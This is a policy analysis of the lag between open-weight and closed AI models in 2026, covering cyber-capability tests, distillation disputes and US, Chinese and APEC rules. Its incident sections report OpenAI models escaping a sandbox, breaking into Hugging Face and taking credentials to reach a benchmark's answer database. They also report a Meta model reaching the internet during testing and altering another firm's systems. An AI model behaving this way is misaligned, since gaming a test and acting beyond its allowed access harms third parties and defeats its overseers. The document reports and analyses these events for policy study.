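Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice president for technological sovereignty, called the cutoff of Anthropic's latest models "another wake-up call" for Europe. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026) quoted her and argued that the ban had damaged Washington's own plan to have the world adopt American AI. Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how American intelligence agencies collected foreigners' internet data. President Obama reassured Americans that one programme did not apply to them, which alarmed people elsewhere, and some Europeans turned to local suppliers. Kerry expected a similar loss of trust in American AI. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* made a similar point, that a total ban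 protects the technology for a while but encourages allies to find alternatives.

Fortune (2026) reported that demand for a fallback was strongest in Europe, but that the most capable open models all came from China. Using one might damage a company's reputation, even if the company ran it on its own infrastructure, and American companies also had to consider that Washington might ban Chinese models. China's top diplomat took the opportunity during the Evian summit to call for a global organisation for AI cooperation, according to *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026). Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, told the G7's leaders that democracies should aim to produce the second most capable AI as well as the first.

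For most users, an open model is more useful as a backup than as a complete replacement. A hospital could use a closed model to summarise patients' records and keep a tested open model on its own machines in case the closed service stopped. The summaries might get worse, but staff would still have them. An electricity company that wanted Mythos to find flaws before attackers did would gain less from such a backup, because an open model some months behind might miss the most serious ones.

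Open models as capable as Mythos may not always be available. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told AFP that if models that capable are dangerous, China will not want them to be open. Allies would then have to negotiate with Washington or Beijing for the strongest models, or build their own.

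## Tests and incidents up to July 2026: what they showed about the risks and uses of open models

After the June ban, governments needed to know how soon anyone could download a model as good at hacking as the ones Washington had restricted. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. That month OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face, whose staff used a Chinese open model to investigate after closed services blocked the work.

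### How AISI measured the lag

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Each was a contender for the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. Testers gave them hacking tasks, looked for earlier closed models that had done about as well, and counted the months between release dates.

The lower figure comes from 70 short exercises. Someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, could do the easiest, while the eight hardest normally require over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February. V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

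The upper figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. The one AISI describes in most detail, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats these simulations as weaker evidence than the exercises because it has fewer networks to test on. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

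Nobody defends these simulated networks, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, so a model that does well on them might still fail against a bank's security team. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they may be slightly more capable than the tests showed. They were also much cheaper to use. At advertised prices, a full attempt on a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, although the extra attempts help only if V4-Pro sometimes gets past the step where it usually stops.

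### Why other estimates differ

The research group Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index that combines benchmarks from many subjects. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. By this test, an open model had caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark scores. If the open model's score had to be higher outright, the average lag was six months.

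Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from the maker of the Firefox browser, gives about 4.4 months. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a human would take. The lag and the difference in task length are related by:

ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

The length of the tasks closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can manage tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^0.8). If the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open one can handle a task of about seven hours. In July Mozilla put the performance gap at 3%, but this is a difference in benchmark scores, and a few points on a benchmark can represent several months of progress.

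The American testing centre, CAISI, found a longer lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model AISI calls V4-Pro. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On its scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

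V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task of difficulty 800, V4 Pro would succeed half the time, Opus 4.6 about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including hacking | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best available each day | Many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
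| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking exercises | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Fitted trend | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |

Much of the disagreement over how far open models trail closed ones comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as closed models released two months earlier. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some private ones. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on a public mathematics test, 97% to 92%, but scored 44% to Opus's 60% on CAISI's private programming test. Epoch also suspects that open-weight developers tune their models to public benchmarks more aggressively than closed developers do. If so, its own estimate of a four-month lag is too low.

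The measured lag also depends on the date of the comparison. AISI measures it on the day an open model comes out, when it is shortest. GLM-5.2 was four months behind in mid-June. If no better open model had appeared by mid-September, open models would then have been seven months behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier on hacking, though some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

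It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimate has fallen from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. Epoch's average rose slightly, from three months before October 2025 to four in 2026. Mozilla found that the length of task open models can manage doubles every 3.9 months, fast enough to overtake closed models in about eleven months if both trends continued. These trends are fitted to so few leading models that a government would be unwise to plan on any of them.

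These estimates all exclude unreleased models, so the best closed models may be further ahead than estimated. This matters more for judging which country leads than for predicting when the public will get an ability that a released model already has.

### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI's first large comparison, in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones. CAISI reported that when testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as leading American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords.

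Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But one of the American models, gpt-oss, was open-weight, so the comparison was between countries and did not isolate the effect of publishing weights. The risk of hijacking also matters most to companies that build on a model, since criminals have little reason to mind if their own tool is easy to jailbreak.

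CAISI also tests for political censorship, and the results depend heavily on the language of the question. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. A European ministry that tested the model only in English could miss most of the censorship.

By July 2026 the results were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with public jailbreaks, and that no publicly available hijacking attack worked on it. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building an attack on a piece of software with no stated criminal purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes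 open models as far behind on safety, which is fair for biology and for building attacks, but GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking suggests that open-weight developers can improve when they try.

CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so the results may not apply to Z.ai's online service, which could have extra filters.

The two governments were able to test Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, before its weights were public. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. On a separate test using 41 real flaws in software from the Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious result, which was running code of its choice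 on the target. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model of any kind to do so only about three months earlier, though the best closed models now succeed six or seven times in ten. The lag between open and closed models can therefore be shorter when measured by first success than by reliable success. First success matters more when an attacker can try many times, and reliable success matters more when a single failure would alert the victim.

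The institutes called the assessment preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model allowed only a few tests. The results were still useful because they came while Moonshot could have changed its mind, although neither institute could have forced it to.

### Can safeguards survive publication?

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so CAISI's refusal tests show only how a model behaves as its developer released it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that open weights make misuse harder to prevent and trace, though they particularly help people with fewer resources.

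OpenAI tried to measure the worst-case risks of gpt-oss-120b before publishing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes a version of the model built to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "high" level of risk in both fields. It may have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open models.

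This is a better basis for a release decision than testing the polished version, because it estimates what an attacker could get from the weights. But it can't rule out that attackers will later find better methods. OpenAI also tested its own product and decided how much risk to accept.

Another approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that a model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering out text related to biological threats when training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of related text, outperforming earlier safeguards by over ten times. They did not do noticeably worse in unrelated subjects. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, and they were far smaller than GLM-5.2 or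 Kimi K3. A larger model might work out more of the missing material from ordinary biology.

Governments have much less evidence about biology than about hacking. AISI warns that its estimate of how far open models lag behind the frontier applies only to hacking, and CAISI scored GLM-5.2's answers to sensitive biology questions for detail but did not check their accuracy. On a general science test, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93%, a difference within the margin of error. Open models could therefore be closer to the frontier in biology than in hacking, although a science test is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen in a laboratory.

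The uncertainty is uncomfortable because the best models have considerable abilities in chemistry and biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that they beat its expert baseline on some open-ended questions in these fields by up to 60%. A version of AISI's lag estimate for biology would probably be more useful to governments now than another measurement of hacking ability.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

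Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were involved. Fortune (2026) reported that they had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate them from outside systems.

The models were apparently looking for the answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. They got onto one of Hugging Face's servers, collected login credentials and reached the database that held the answers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites a Bloomberg report that this took hours and would have taken a skilled person weeks. The models also accessed a limited set of internal data, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models on its site.

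Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion by American closed models. Two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, blocked requests from the American company's investigators. According to The Stack, the investigators instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released a month earlier.

GLM-5.2 works with attack code regardless of who the user is. This made it useful to investigators, but CAISI criticized it for the same behavior because it helps intruders just as readily. Closed providers could help investigators without also helping intruders by approving security teams in advance and relaxing the filters for them, as Anthropic already did for selected users of Mythos. That would help large companies more than a small hospital that has never applied for approval and discovers a break-in outside working hours.

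The incident is good evidence that defenders need a model no supplier can block. It is weaker evidence that they need frontier models with open weights, since GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models and was still good enough. It also doesn't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall, because an attacker who uses one privately may leave no record of which model they used.

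The attack came from closed models. OpenAI kept the weights secret, but its models still got out during the company's own work. A government that regulated only the publication of weights would have missed this risk.

### How much time a limit on a closed model buys

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability that no other model has, and a government bars the public from using it. The public gets the ability when the government lifts the limit or when somebody publishes an open model that matches it. So, roughly:

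time bought = the shorter of the limit's length and the time until an open model catches up

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. If open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, a comparable open model would arrive between 9 October 2026 and 9 January 2027. A permanent ban from 12 June would therefore have delayed public access to such a model by 119 to 211 days. The actual withdrawal kept Fable from the public for 19 days, 9% to 16% of that time.

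In December 2026 the prediction turned out to be about right. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open model whose weights came out in November matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security. That was about five months after Mythos 5's release. By then the best closed models had improved further. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models beat the institute's hardest network in every run they completed, which neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro had managed.

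The calculation can overstate what a limit achieves. Anthropic's tests suggested that other models, one of them open-weight, could already do what had alarmed officials about Fable. If so, the ban did not delay the spread of that ability. The calculation can also understate the effect if open-weight developers train their models partly on a closed model's answers, because cutting off public access to that model may slow them and lengthen the lag. AISI also cautioned in July that its estimate did not predict how soon open models would repeat a jump as large as the one closed models made in April.

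Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded that arguments over restricting such models no longer matter much. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had just urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren agreed with them that governments could no longer limit these abilities to well-meaning users. This is a persuasive argument against relying on restrictions for years, but a few months of restrictions would still give a software company enough time to find and repair many of the worst flaws in its products.

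AISI's case for the delay depends on defenders using the best closed models while attackers wait for open ones. The June ban undermined this at first because it blocked vetted defenders along with everyone else. A limit that exempted them from the first day would have gained the same 19 days and let defenders make better use of that time.

Repairs also have to reach users. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It derived the attacks from repairs that Mozilla had made but users had not yet received. Even if defenders find flaws in the months before an open model is released, an attacker with that model can use the repairs to locate those flaws if each repair takes weeks to reach users.

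## July to December 2026: Chinese open models and the American exemption for domestic ones

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, the US government accused Moonshot of copying American models and threatened sanctions. In the same week, the 21 members of APEC, including the United States and China, encouraged one another to support secure open-source models. The US government did not ban Chinese models in the end. In August, it reportedly exempted American open models from the safety review it had designed for the strongest new models. In October, the Chinese government proposed export controls on AI that would also not restrict most open releases.

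### The case against Moonshot

*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that K3 ranked third on one independent index of model capability, second on another and first on a leaderboard for coding web pages. Moonshot said that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models". American technology shares fell anyway, much as they had after DeepSeek released R1.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models, meaning that it trained its own model on their answers. According to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026), the White House alleged that Moonshot had improperly used both Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". The Entity List names foreign organisations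 that American companies may not supply with controlled goods or technology without a licence. The Commerce Department was also investigating whether Chinese developers had obtained advanced American chips. Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reports that an official described talks about listing Moonshot as preliminary.

The public evidence doesn't show how much distillation contributed to K3. Because of the June ban, Fable had been open to the public for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot announced K3, so Fable's answers probably influenced only the last stages of training, if any. Dean Ball doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance, although his employer, OpenAI, has reason to complain about the practice. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, also thought people overstated the effect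 of distillation.

China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused Washington of stigmatising Chinese companies on fabricated grounds. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries.

The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency repeated the charge more formally in a joint advisory on 8 September, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Paganini (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* that the agencies dated the campaigns to late 2024 or earlier and considered them central to how these companies build AI. According to CyberScoop, the companies allegedly spread millions of requests across many accounts and platforms.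 Beijing called the accusations groundless the next day (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

Distillation matters for safety because it can move an ability from a closed model into one that anyone can download, without the original's filters and account checks. If the agencies are right about its importance, closed developers can delay dangerous open models by guarding their own services. Anthropic tried this in October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes how the company stopped users from editing a conversation's history to draw out the model's reasoning, and built a system to detect accounts that extract answers in bulk. Anthropic said this cut the reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%, but cost it some revenue and inconvenienced honest customers.

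This is a rough test of the accusation. If distillation is as central as the agencies say, Chinese open models should fall further behind during 2027, at least if other American companies adopt similar defences, whereas the gap should hardly change if Ball and Lambert are right. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open model that matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 in November, came too soon after the new defences to be much evidence either way.

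### How the threat of a ban faded

The administration had been reluctant to act even before K3. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but that the administration had held back to avoid friction with Beijing.

After K3, officials considered ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings as options. Sharma reported that the administration was also weighing an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. By 15 October, according to Zhou, the government had not added any Chinese developer of open models to the Entity List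 over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on the practice. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suggested that companies' own defences had made government action less urgent.

A ban would have been hard to justify and perhaps harder to enforce. Uren opposed one because American companies have good reasons to use Chinese weights, which are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and are useful for security work. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) compared a ban to the punitive American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it said had raised prices and reduced choice at home while Chinese manufacturers gained ground everywhere else.

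The legal basis was also doubtful. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) wrote that Washington had no legal tool for controlling weights after it rescinded the January 2025 export rule. That claim is too strong for closed models, as Anthropic's experience in June showed, but seems broadly right for weights that are already public. Sharma thought a ban on downloading might be unlawful and noted that every restriction Congress had enacted worked through the government's own purchasing.

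MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, agreed that banning open models in general was a terrible idea but rejected the claim that banning particular dangerous ones would be useless. Most people download weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. A banned model would still circulate underground, but ordinary businesses would not use it.

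MacCarthy's argument is strongest for the largest models, because their users mostly rent hardware. A ban would do little about small models or a foreign intelligence service with its own computers.

### What APEC's members endorsed that week

On 23 July, the day after the White House accused Moonshot, APEC's digital ministers met in Chengdu, China. In their statement (APEC, 2026), the ministers urged members to back open-source work that has "strong security assurance" at every stage, from building a model to deploying it, while respecting security, data protection and intellectual property. The next day, a high-level forum on AI in the same city repeated the ministers' sentence in APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026).

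The ministers issued the first text together, and the second is in the name of the member economies. Neither lists its endorsers individually or records an objection. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada and China therefore all count as endorsers of both. The EU, the United Kingdom and India are not APEC members, but they had all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, whose clause on open-source applications is vaguer.

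APEC went further than the Paris and New Delhi summits by naming security as a quality a model should have before a government supports it. But the ministers did not define security assurance, propose a test or say who would judge the results. Elsewhere in their statement they expressed concern about data breaches, online scams and deliberate misuse of AI, but did not mention biological weapons or loss of human control. In software, security assurance normally means evidence that a product resists attack. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 would do fairly well by that standard, even though it readily helps users build attacks on other software.

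The intellectual property condition suited both of the largest members. The United States could say that K3 did not qualify for support because Moonshot had stolen from Anthropic. China denied the theft and could therefore promote K3 under the same condition.

### A secret review with an exemption

By early August the administration had finished the voluntary review framework that Trump's June order called for, and it expected American companies to submit their best closed models for testing. Open-weight models made by American companies were reportedly exempt (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*), and the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

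Hess limited the exemption to American developers, while MacCarthy understood it to include Chinese open models. The difference has little effect on what the government can learn about Chinese models, because Moonshot is unlikely to volunteer for an American review and officials can download Chinese weights and test them. In granting the exemption, the government was favouring domestic companies if Hess is right, or treating publication itself as a reason to skip the review if MacCarthy is right, but neither criterion measures how dangerous a model is.

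The secrecy also caused practical problems. Moonshot offered K3 online for eleven days before publishing the weights. An American company planning the same could not learn from any public text whether its model counted as open during that period, when it could still decide not to publish the weights. Allied governments could not find out what, if anything, American officials had checked.

MacCarthy's best example is Meta, which began selling Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, through an online service on 9 July. During a cybersecurity test in an environment that an outside testing company had set up incorrectly, the model got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed the incident on 5 August. It planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Only version 1.2 would escape the review, even though Meta could not recall it once it was published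 and could switch off version 1.1 within hours if a serious fault appeared.

### Is the exemption defensible?

Some people defend the exemption by saying that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy replied that closed models can lose their safeguards too, for instance through fine-tuning or distillation, and that the risk of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out.

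A better reply is that the government can test the model's capabilities instead of its safeguards. It can remove the refusals itself and then measure what the model can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b before publishing it. MacCarthy cited a researcher who asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus and received an answer. The model did not refuse, but only a capability test could establish whether its answer would have worked.

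A stronger defence of the exemption is based on marginal risk. K3's weights have been public since July, so an American open model that does no better than K3 gives attackers little they don't already have. In the 32-step simulated attack, K3 averaged step 17 and the best closed models step 28.5. An American open model that reached step 15 would add very little to the danger of hacking, but the exemption as reported also covers one that reached step 25, which would add a great deal.

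The exemption for American models therefore matched the risk reasonably well in August 2026, but it is a poor rule for later. The administration's policy since 2025 has been to help American developers produce the world's leading open models. If that works, the exempt models will be the ones that add the most risk. The Biden administration's export rule handled a similar problem by comparing closed models with the best published one. An exemption limited to models no stronger than those already public would follow the same reasoning.

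The competitive argument against review is that it slows American developers while Chinese ones keep publishing. Brookings warned that domestic rules penalising open models would favour closed ones in the United States and give other countries the lead in open models. The burden would be heaviest for startups, which have fewer staff than OpenAI to deal with officials. But K3's release suggests the delay could be short. British and American testers published a preliminary assessment in the eleven days between the model's announcement and the release of its weights, and Moonshot still released the weights on time. The June order allowed a review of at most 30 days, far less than the four to seven months by which open models trailed closed ones at hacking.

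MacCarthy also made a diplomatic argument against the exemption. The United States and China began a dialogue on advanced AI in September and set up a channel for reporting incidents. If every model had to comply with American safety checks before it could be sold in the United States, Washington would have something to offer Beijing in return for cooperation on dangerous open models. Exempting open models gives up that leverage. The leverage would be limited, though, because a developer that releases its weights for free can do without American customers more easily than one that sells access.

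### What the companies asked for

MacCarthy attributed the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. The best-known statement of the industry's case is an open letter hosted by Microsoft. Thirty-two companies and organisations signed it on 24 July, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), and more than 270 had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

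OpenAI, Google and Amazon, which all sell access to closed models, signed the August version of Microsoft's letter, as did Meta, Mistral and Cohere. Anthropic is not among the signatories. The closed developers' signatures complicate the common account that such companies are trying to suppress open models. An anonymous source had told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months, but by August at least two of those laboratories publicly opposed broad restrictions.

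The signatories asked the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also defended distillation as a normal technique and asked for targeted legal remedies against unlawful distillation. They praised rigorous evaluation and attempts to break models as advantages of openness and did not ask for an exemption from testing, so a government could grant all their requests and still test open models before release. MacCarthy's complaint that the campaign "overshot its mark" is a fair criticism of the resulting policy, but less so of the letter.

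Their preference for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" is harder to accept. It has the same weakness as NTIA's 2024 approach, because proof of harm may come only after a dangerous model is public, and the letter offers no better answer.

### Beijing's tiers

Chinese officials were also uneasy about strong open models. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", but his next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued that Beijing wanted both and had not decided how to balance them, though some observers concluded from the speech that it had settled the matter. The government could have stopped the release of K3, so it presumably judged the risk acceptable.

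Cheung and Wang explain what Beijing gains from open weights. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, and publishing models lets developers elsewhere help improve them. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to published weights. State bodies can also run the models offline, on secret data, without a foreign supplier. An engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang a Chinese version of the marginal-risk argument, saying that publication added little danger for China because most people lack the hardware to run the largest models at scale and because the United States has stronger models anyway.

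In May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of regulation at a meeting convened by China's Supreme People's Court. Developers would only have to register basic open-source technology with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. The most sensitive technology would in principle stay unpublished, or the state would allow only limited release. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted a list of forbidden releases, such as a model that could help someone work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon. Reuters reported in July that the commerce ministry had also discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

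### The October draft

On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the draft would prohibit the export of some technologies and restrict others, which would need a licence. The prohibited list includes AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code and, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. AI that helps people find flaws in software is only restricted. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) names the most capable general models among the main targets.

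The controls would be much looser for open releases. A company publishing AI technology could obtain an automatic licence almost as soon as it applied, the commerce ministry said in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). The controls would not cover technology that is already public. They would also exclude ordinary online access to Chinese models, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported.

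This has the same odd result as the American export rule of January 2025. A Chinese developer that wanted to install a restricted model privately on a Malaysian ministry's servers would need an export licence, which the Chinese government could refuse. If it posted the same weights online for the whole world, it would get a licence almost automatically.

| How a developer supplies a strong model | American review, August 2026, as reported | Chinese draft, October 2026 | EU AI Act, for a systemic-risk model |
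|---|---|---|---|
| Its own online service | American developers expected to submit the model | No export control | Full duties |
| Published weights | American models exempt; accounts differ on Chinese ones | Automatic licence for restricted technology | Full duties |
| Private copy for a foreign customer | Not reported | Licence needed; automatic if the developer uses its own overseas cloud | Full duties |

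Officials could interpret the ban on malicious-code technology narrowly, as covering only tools built to produce malware, or broadly enough to include any general model that is good enough at hacking. Under the broad interpretation, exporting such a model would be prohibited, and an automatic licence would presumably not be available. The draft would then contain something like Chen's top tier after all, without describing it as a limit on open models.

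In ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry also promised to remove technologies from the list as they become outdated. A Chinese company might therefore have to keep its newest model private but be free to publish it a year later, when better models exist. The effect would be similar to judging models by marginal risk, though the ministry may mainly have wanted to protect a commercial lead.

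The consultation on the draft ended on 15 November. Exporters have to register transfers of the listed technologies until the final version takes effect. Z.ai released the GLM-5.3 weights in October, while the draft was open for comment (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026), and the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights followed in November.

### What partners would lose if Chinese weights stopped

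In *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, Gradient Flow does not expect Chinese open models to disappear. But it advises companies that build on them to keep a backup supplier, because future versions may not be released with downloadable weights everywhere at the same time.

A government with copies of today's models could keep using them, but they would age. The gap would grow roughly as follows:

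months behind = gap when the last model came out + months since then

Kimi K3.1 Pro was about five months behind the closed frontier at hacking when it came out. If Beijing stopped all further releases and nobody else published anything better, a country still relying on it a year after its release would be about 17 months behind. That gap would matter for defending a network against attackers with newer tools, though it might not for summarising documents.

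The effects would reach well beyond China's usual customers. Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Alibaba's Qwen, and developers have published more than 100,000 models derived from it on Hugging Face, according to Cheung and Wang. Sharma considered this dependence shallow for now, since a ministry that can retrain an American model next quarter can still switch.

A decision in Beijing to close Chinese models would have some safety benefits, since attackers would wait longer for each new ability and software companies would have more time to repair flaws. It would also weaken the main defence of the American exemption. The best American open model, rather than a Chinese one, would set the level of what anyone can download, and each new one would add more risk. The United States would then be exempting the models that most needed testing.

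### Congress and industry at the end of the year

Congress focused on which models the government itself may use. In December 2025 it had already ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. On 1 October 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would stop federal agencies from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on those models. If the bill passed, an American company that had built a payroll program on Qwen could no longer sell it to the government.

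A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would ban the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, and models substantially derived from theirs through fine-tuning, distillation or compression. The ban seems to cover Nvidia's compressed version of GLM-5.2, which Brookings says Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in. The FIREWALL Act has exceptions for security research, which would be the sensible way to allow such work. Both measures were still proposals in mid-October, according to Zhou.

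Purchasing bans can protect government systems from hidden flaws and from dependence on a Chinese supplier. They don't stop criminals from downloading K3, and they don't help decide whether an American company should publish a stronger model.

Industry meanwhile tried to supply an alternative. Reflection AI, an American startup, published its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October. Nvidia had invested about $800 million in the company and was discussing closer ties. Nvidia profits from any open model that people run on its chips. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

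### How other partners treat Chinese models

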